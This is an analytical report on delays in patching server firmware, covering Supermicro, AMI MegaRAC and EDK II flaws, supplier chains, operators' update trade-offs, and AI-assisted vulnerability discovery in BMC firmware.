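Moore's talk includes one actual count of firmware versions. It covers 694 HPE servers, at 84 organizations, that still had their factory passwords. Almost all used iLO 4, an old BMC whose last firmware release was 2.82. Of the 694 servers, 269 (39%) were running that release, most of the others had older versions, and 25 had no recorded version.

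Moore chose these servers by their passwords, so neglected machines are probably overrepresented. Even so, someone had apparently installed the final firmware on 269 servers without ever changing the password, so good firmware maintenance and good security settings don't always go together.

Neither Moore nor Lava counted GPU firmware versions. A BMC normally shows these versions only to logged-in users, so an outside scanner can't read them without breaking in. A proper census would need operators to share their inventories.

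### Supermicro's three rounds of repair

Supermicro's BMCs are meant to accept only firmware that Supermicro has signed, but the company needed three attempts to fix the check that enforces this. The flaws let someone with administrator access to a BMC install altered firmware, which would be very hard to remove.

After Supermicro's first fix, the security company Binarly examined the rest of the code and found two more flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. Binarly's Matrosov said the flaws affected large numbers of Supermicro servers, including in AI data centers, according to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*. The repairs took more than a year in all, and the last round came in January 2026.

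The final fix keeps old images off an updated BMC by checking their layout. Signatures on the old, vulnerable firmware are still valid because Supermicro hadn't changed its signing keys. A security floor would be more reliable because it doesn't depend on the image's layout. New keys would also have worked, but they could have blocked harmless earlier releases too.

Suppose each BMC update takes a server out of service for 65 minutes, with about 25 for the update, as on a DGX H100, and 40 for the allowance used earlier. An operator with 2,000 eight-GPU servers would lose 52,000 GPU-hours by installing all three rounds. Installing only the last round would reduce the loss to a third of that but leave the servers vulnerable for the whole year.

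### AMI MegaRAC, from disclosure to attacks

CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, that lets an attacker skip the BMC's login and create an administrator account. The security company Eclypsium found it, and GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, dates the public record to 11 March 2025. According to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, the disclosure included code that demonstrated the attack.

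On 25 June 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Moore says it was the first BMC flaw on that list. The attacks must have started before the listing, so operators had at most 15 weeks between disclosure and the first officially confirmed attacks.

Operators couldn't use all of that time, because they first had to wait for their server makers to adapt AMI's fix. Maruccia warned in *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* that a given server maker might not have released a patch. Meta took five weeks to get an urgent network-card fix onto 96% of servers. At that pace, an operator would have needed the finished firmware within ten weeks of AMI's disclosure to have updated nearly all its servers by the time CISA listed the flaw.

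### The network-boot flaw of October 2026

Most server BIOSes are based on EDK II, an open-source codebase. ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026) names AMI, Insyde and Phoenix among the firmware suppliers that use it. In October 2026, a flaw in EDK II's network-boot code, CVE-2026-97631, became public. An attacker on the network can use it to crash a server during startup or, in some cases, take control of the server before the operating system loads. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) reports a severity rating of 9.5 out of 10.

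The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that an AI review system at Google flagged it in May 2026, and that an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September. News of the flaw leaked before the fixes were ready.

*The Bug That Boots* (Hermes, 2026), a blog that seems to be machine-written, dates the advisory to 22 October and says it still listed the flaw as unpatched on the 28th. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) said the same day that patches might already be available for some systems and should come soon for others. By 2 December, almost six weeks after the advisory, the fix to the shared code was out, but firmware for most servers was still on its way and operators had mostly not begun their own work.

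Despite its 9.5 severity rating, the flaw puts only servers that boot over a network at risk. EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) explains that an attacker must also know the target's firmware build to take control. ThreatRoundup reports no known attacks, although exploit code is already public.

Both limits are weaker in a GPU fleet. Operators often install servers over the network, so they can't always turn network boot off. And if every server has the same firmware, an attacker needs to identify the build only once.

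### How much time suppliers take

Vulnerable BIOS code can also stay in use because operators have no fix to install. Suhanov privately reported several problems to the EDK II maintainers on 25 December 2024, according to *CVE-2024-13745, EDK II* (2026). The technical discussion ended within a month. Suhanov asked for news a year later, and by 29 May 2026 still knew of no fix.

In the other case, the security researcher Sarvepalli (2026) records that AMI and Cisco received notice of a flaw on 8 April 2026. AMI confirmed the next day that it was affected. Cisco's statement about its UCS servers is dated 7 September, five months later. Cisco may have known much earlier whether they were affected and waited for an agreed publication date, so the gap doesn't measure how long the repair took.

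| Flaw | First known report or discovery | Public | Latest recorded state of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro update check | Before the first fix | In stages | Third round in January 2026 |
| AMI MegaRAC login | Before March 2025 | 11 March 2025 | In attackers' use by June 2025, with no guarantee of a server maker's fix |
| EDK II network boot | May 2026 | October 2026 | Shared code fixed by 2 December 2026, most server firmware not |
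| EDK II flaws reported by Suhanov | 25 December 2024 | 29 May 2026 | No fix known to Suhanov |
| BIOS flaw at AMI and Cisco | By 8 April 2026 | September 2026 | Cisco advisory published |

The chain of suppliers is the best-documented cause of delay in these histories. Each company must wait for the one before it, so the delays add up. If the shared code's maintainers take four weeks to write a fix, the BIOS supplier four weeks to adapt it, the server maker six weeks to test it and the operator five weeks to install it, servers stay vulnerable for 19 weeks even though nobody has been especially slow.

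Incomplete fixes are also well documented, though mainly in the Supermicro case. They are worse than ordinary delays in that an operator who has installed the fix believes the problem is solved, and an inventory that compares versions with the baseline will show no discrepancy.

### When support has ended

Some vulnerabilities are never fixed. Slashdot's *Hackable Intel and Lenovo Hardware That Went Undetected For 5 Years* describes one in Intel and Lenovo server hardware that neither company will patch. It came from an open-source package that several manufacturers had built into their products, some indirectly. By the time Binarly identified the affected machines in 2024, support for them had ended.

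Old hardware is common on company networks. Moore counted 14,579 HPE controllers that gave out a hash for the administrator account, and 54% of them were iLO 4, which HPE no longer updates. A newly discovered flaw in iLO 4 may remain until the owner scraps the server.

This probably affects GPU fleets less for now. NVIDIA was still releasing firmware for the DGX A100 in early 2026, almost six years after that machine came out. But owners may sell their older GPU servers shortly before support ends, leaving the buyers with few ways to fix new flaws.

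### Causes on the operator's side

Sometimes a fix goes uninstalled for years after its release, a delay that the supply chain can't explain. Ars Technica mentions an earlier attack on HP servers in which the intruders used a flaw that HP had patched four years before.

Poor inventory might help explain why vulnerable firmware stays in use. Of the 694 HPE servers that Moore found with factory passwords, 490 were blades, which slide into a shared enclosure. Administrators set blades up through the enclosure rather than one controller at a time, so they could easily forget that each blade has a BMC with its own account and firmware. Meta similarly couldn't tell which network cards had activated a fix. However, 269 of the servers with factory passwords ran the final iLO 4 release, so an organization can overlook a password and still keep the firmware current.

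Requalification, which means testing new firmware before approving it for the fleet, is harder to judge because none of these histories include how long an operator spent on it. Earlier sections suggest that watching a test group for 13 days is reasonable, and large operators may need more time to run full-size training jobs. That would explain weeks of delay but not years.

The computing time lost to an update can justify a short delay in updating more easily than a long one. A full update of the 2,000-server fleet loses 32,000 GPU-hours. If an intruder forced the whole fleet offline for a day, the outage would lose 384,000. Counting only computing time, the update is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an outage by more than about 8 percentage points. For a week-long outage, the threshold is about 1.2 points.

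An operator with a closed management network might reasonably consider a single flaw less dangerous than that and wait for the next scheduled update. But one update often fixes many flaws, and the calculation leaves out the possible theft of data and model weights, which could be worth far more than a day of computing.

Fear of updates that can't be undone has the least support here. No operator in these cases reported refusing a fix for that reason, and many BMCs apparently still accept old firmware. Moore's second talk, given at DEF CON and also called *Lights Out*, lists forcing a firmware downgrade among the steps open to an attacker, and TechSpot reports that someone with limited access can sometimes install an older, vulnerable version. The fear makes more sense for hardware with documented limits on rollback, such as Hopper GPUs that use Secure AI, but showing that it delays updates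 there would require evidence from operators.

### The case for waiting

Operators who delay updates have good reasons, including the risk that a fix will break something that works. SecurityWeek reported that PixieFAIL, an earlier group of nine flaws in EDK II's network-boot code, affected Arm, Insyde, Phoenix, AMI and Microsoft. Ubuntu's developers later released fixes for their version of EDK II, which starts virtual machines, but the update broke network boot. They withdrew the fixes for two of the flaws on 28 November 2025, according to Linux Compatible's *[USN-7894-2] EDK II regression* (2025).

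Installing the first update immediately could leave virtual machines unable to start over the network. Anyone who waited a few weeks avoided this problem and ended up no less secure, since the two flaws were open again for everybody. The same mistake could have been much harder to undo on a physical server.

The other main argument is that attackers can't reach a BMC on an isolated network. This is largely true of attackers on the internet, where only six of the 694 HPE servers with factory passwords were exposed.

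But a network meant to be isolated often isn't fully closed off. On some servers, the BMC can share a network port with the main system, so a cable that appears to carry only ordinary traffic also reaches the BMC. Provisioning software can also provide a way in. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program that sets up physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a server could send commands to its BMC through Ironic, without direct access to the management network.

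A third route to the BMC is through the server itself. Moore lists several internal connections that let someone with administrator rights on the operating system reach the BMC, in some cases without a BMC password. This matters most to companies that rent out whole servers, because each customer has those rights. Moore notes that such companies turn off one of these connections for this reason.

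Putting all BMCs on one isolated network can help an intruder who already controls one of them, because the intruder can then reach the others, which may have weaker defenses. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 flaws in BMC firmware used in data centers and wrote nine working exploits. NVIDIA warns that one compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet. Moore recommends giving each BMC its own network segment where possible.

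Delaying an update for a few weeks is therefore a sensible precaution if the operator spends that time testing it on a small group of servers, with IPMI off and the BMCs separated from one another. The same delay on a flat network, without testing, only gives attackers more time. Once attackers are exploiting a flaw, as with MegaRAC in June 2025, the argument for waiting is weak for any BMC they could plausibly reach.

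### AI finds flaws faster than makers can fix them

Moore used AI models for much of his research. They processed 38 billion tokens between 1 July and 2 August 2026 and helped unpack and examine 282 firmware versions from 40 makers. The work produced 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them critical or high in severity, and 35 draft advisories for eight makers. By comparison, Moore says that researchers had published only one new flaw in the core IPMI protocol since 2013.

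Moore's team raised 620 leads during its audits of individual makers. Most were wrong and others were already known, so people still had a lot of checking to do. The team used half of its tokens to measure how widespread the problems were, and only 6% to develop exploits.

Moore also gave the same HPE firmware to eight models and compared their results on 12 known entries. All eight models found six of them, but two were each found by only one model. A maker that checks its code with a single model could therefore miss flaws that someone else's model will find.

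The new findings raised the estimated risk, although the machines themselves hadn't changed. Using only flaws known before the project, Moore estimated that an attacker without a password could easily take over 2.0% of the internet hosts. Including the new flaws raised the estimate to 22.9%. On company networks, it rose from 8.3% to 29.2%.

Makers are struggling to keep up with disclosure. Moore left one session out of his DEF CON talk "while the vendors catch up on disclosure". His company, runZero, lists eight affected product families in *Lights Out BMC Research*, including OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell and AMI, but is withholding the details until the makers have had time to respond. The post *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed the OpenBMC flaws on 15 September.

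Withholding details of a flaw is less useful if others can find it themselves. Google's and Anthropic's models found the EDK II flaw within about four months of each other, the second one from source code alone. An attacker with a similar model could do the same without telling the makers.

For operators, the number of flaws matters less than the number of releases. Moore's 123 findings cover 31 makers, with no more than 12 for any one maker, and a maker can fix a dozen flaws in a single update. If a 2,000-server fleet had to install a full update every month instead of every quarter, it would lose 384,000 GPU-hours a year, only about 0.3% of its capacity. Testing would be a bigger problem, because 13 days of observation plus a 30-day rollout takes longer than a month, so each release would overlap with the next.

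Governments are also asking for faster fixes. runZero describes a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, that includes three-day deadlines. To update 2,000 servers in three days at two hours each, an operator would have to take 56 out of service at a time, day and night. That is less than 3% of the fleet, which the operator can spare. But if a single training job used the whole fleet, each batch of updates could interrupt it, stopping it 36 times in three days. The deadline would also leave almost no time to discover whether the new firmware was faulty.

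A faulty update can do widespread damage if it reaches every machine at once. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update added data for detecting attacks rather than repairing a flaw, and CrowdStrike released it to everyone without first trying it on a small group of customers. Staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

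A bad firmware release could take even longer to recover from than the CrowdStrike update, which was software. A server that no longer starts may need a new board, and a raised minimum security version could prevent operators from reinstalling the earlier firmware.
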